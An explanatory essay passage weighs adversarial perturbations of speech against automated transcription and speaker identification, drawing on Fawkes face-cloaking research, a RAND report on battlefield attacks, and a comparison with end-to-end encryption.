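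Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly argue that users are at a disadvantage because they must act first. A user alters a photo once, before posting it, while whoever collects the photo can choose a model afterwards or wait for a better one. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and didn't work against MagFace, a method published eight months later. Updating Fawkes didn't help people who had already posted photos. A newer version made one recogniser fail every time, but when half of a person's photos had the new protection and half had the old, the recogniser failed 6% of the time.

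The researchers found the same pattern in general image recognition. Perturbations they built against four leading models from around 2015 also misled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

The argument from time applies to stored calls, such as those in the Israeli archive, but not to live captions that nobody saves. Fawkes corrupts the data a model learns from, while a perturbed call misleads a model that already exists. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say the attacker has the advantage in the second kind of attack, because the defender has to commit to a model first. But this assumes that the defender gets only one attempt. An agency that stores the call can transcribe it again with a model that didn't exist when the speaker chose the perturbation.

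People protecting their speech have some advantages over people protecting their photos. A photo of someone at 20 can identify them at 30, but a plan to meet tonight is of little use to the police next month. One unaltered photo can also undo the protection of all the others, while one unprotected call reveals only what the speaker said in it. These advantages don't help if the call reveals a journalist's source or contains a confession, since both stay sensitive for years. Voices also change slowly, so voice identification is much more similar to face recognition.

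Researchers disagree about how well a perturbation works on recognisers other than the one it was built for. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, found that perturbations from gradient-based searches almost never transferred. They usually failed even on a second copy of the same recogniser, trained separately on the same data with the same settings. Another survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), disputes this, with published examples that transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's recogniser. If the first survey is right about a given method, a second current recogniser would be enough, and the agency wouldn't need to wait for a better one.

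Not all methods are so fragile. Jin's team built AudioShield's perturbation on DeepSpeech 2, a design from 2015, and it still spoiled 85% of transcripts by Whisper large-v3, which came out in 2023. A perturbation can evidently keep working against several generations of recognisers if their developers don't defend against it. But the words are still in the recording, and a recogniser as good as a human listener would transcribe them. The protection will therefore probably fail eventually, at a time the speaker can't predict.

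Rechecking old calls need not be expensive either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined an accurate face recogniser with a more robust one, which ran only when the first one's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of normal photos needed both. If the same share of calls needed both, and both recognisers cost the same to run, the second would add about 2% to the computing bill.

### Raising the cost of listening to everyone

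Supporters of these tools can reply that they are useful even if they don't protect someone an agency has chosen to target. Mass monitoring depends on cheap software, and an agency that relies on people instead can listen to only a few calls. Most people are not targets, so if the software failed, they would be in roughly the same situation as before automatic transcription.

This is a good argument if many people use the tool. Suppose an agency intercepts a million calls a day and has staff to listen to 2,000. If 100,000 callers alter their speech, the staff can hear at most 2% of those calls. If only 500 callers do, and software can spot the altered sound, the staff can listen to all 500. Those callers would have been safer leaving their speech unaltered, among the other 999,500. The early users of a privacy tool, who may include the people most at risk, are therefore the most likely to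 be overheard.

Wide use also gives the agency a reason to respond. Once 100,000 people use the same program, training a recogniser on its output is clearly worth the money, and that recogniser can also transcribe the stored calls. The public probably gets a real but temporary benefit, which would last longest if phone makers turned on varied perturbations by default.

A tool can also do harm by encouraging people to take risks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that privacy-conscious people who would never have posted photos now do so because they trust Fawkes. Similarly, a caller who would have saved a sensitive subject for a private meeting might discuss it on a "protected" line. The researchers conclude that only legislation can solve the problem for facial recognition.

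### What a perturbation leaves exposed

End-to-end encryption scrambles a call on the speaker's device so that only the other person's device can unscramble it. The table compares it with a perturbation.

| Threat | Perturbation | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Software that intercepts the call | May get the words wrong | Gets nothing readable |
| A person who intercepts the call | Understands it | Gets nothing readable |
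| A better recogniser next year | May get the words right | Still needs the key |
| A microphone in the room or spyware on the phone | May get the words wrong, if the perturbation is added early enough | Gets everything |
| Records of who called whom, when and for how long | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |

Engineers design ciphers to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything except the secret key, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. With perturbed speech, neither the listener nor an eavesdropper needs a key to understand the words. The perturbation works only while the eavesdropper's software has a particular weakness.

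For a call between two smartphones, an encrypted calling app is far better than a perturbation. A perturbation is worth considering where encryption is unavailable, as on a prison telephone, or where the microphone is in the room. The two can also be combined, because a device like Mathov's or VoiceSecure can alter the speech before the phone encrypts it.

Neither hides the metadata, which is the record of the call rather than its content. A series of calls to a lawyer, a clinic and a newspaper can reveal a good deal even if none of them is transcribed. Encrypted apps can limit what the phone company sees, but the app's operator may still hold some of these records.

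Altered speech may also attract attention. A detector trained on photos altered with Fawkes and LowKey was tested on people it hadn't seen before. It found 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the police might single out people for trying to hide. Encrypted calls are easy to recognise too, but so many people use encrypted apps by default that making such a call reveals little about the caller.

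### Whether it would work in a war

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked how much of this threatens the US military. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from drone cameras, radar and radio interception. They concluded that adversarial attacks for hiding things pose less risk than academic papers imply, because the attacks require a lot of knowledge and simpler tricks often work better.

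Their test on speech used Mandarin recordings of 100 people and a program that identifies speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair because Carlini and Wagner designed the perturbation to mislead a transcription model, not a speaker identifier. The RAND team accepted that it works on transcription when delivered as a file. But when the team transmitted altered and unaltered clips with a small radio device, both arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe. The radio link itself defeated the recogniser, so the test gives little evidence about whether the perturbation would have survived a cleaner link.

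The crude changes are easier to detect. In a statistical plot, recordings with static, low volume or a low sampling rate stood apart from normal speech, while the calculated perturbation was much harder to pick out. The defender can also train on many sampling rates, or reduce all recordings to the lowest one. The team left encryption out of the test because it would have made the messages unreadable, and an army that can encrypt its radio traffic has little need to fool the enemy's recogniser.

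The other experiments show how hard it is to stay hidden from a system that checks repeatedly. Printed patterns on a Jeep worked against the drone's software at low altitude but not above about 100 feet. Even if such a pattern succeeded in 99% of video frames, software checking 30 frames a second would identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds, assuming independent errors. Each time a speaker repeats a listed word on a call, the system likewise has another chance to recognize it.

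Adapting was also easy once the defender knew the trick. In a simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar model's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy can use an attack only once if the defender discovers it. They also recommend combining several kinds of sensor, since a pattern that fools a camera does not affect a radio interceptor. For phone calls, the equivalent would be combining the transcript with the caller's voice, location and contacts.

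The RAND report is less dismissive of audio attacks than of image attacks. It cites FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker identification that needs no access to the model's internals. In laboratory tests, it succeeded 34% to 68% of the time on other models and 70% to 100% over the air. Those tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. The RAND team thought such attacks "could be approaching operational relevance".

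Discovering the attack may be the hard part for the defender. People notice false alarms because they waste time, but they usually don't read messages that the software wrongly treats as harmless. The RAND team therefore advises having people spot-check the software's output. An agency that never listens to the calls its software doesn't flag could miss altered speech for months, even if it already has the means to retrain the software.
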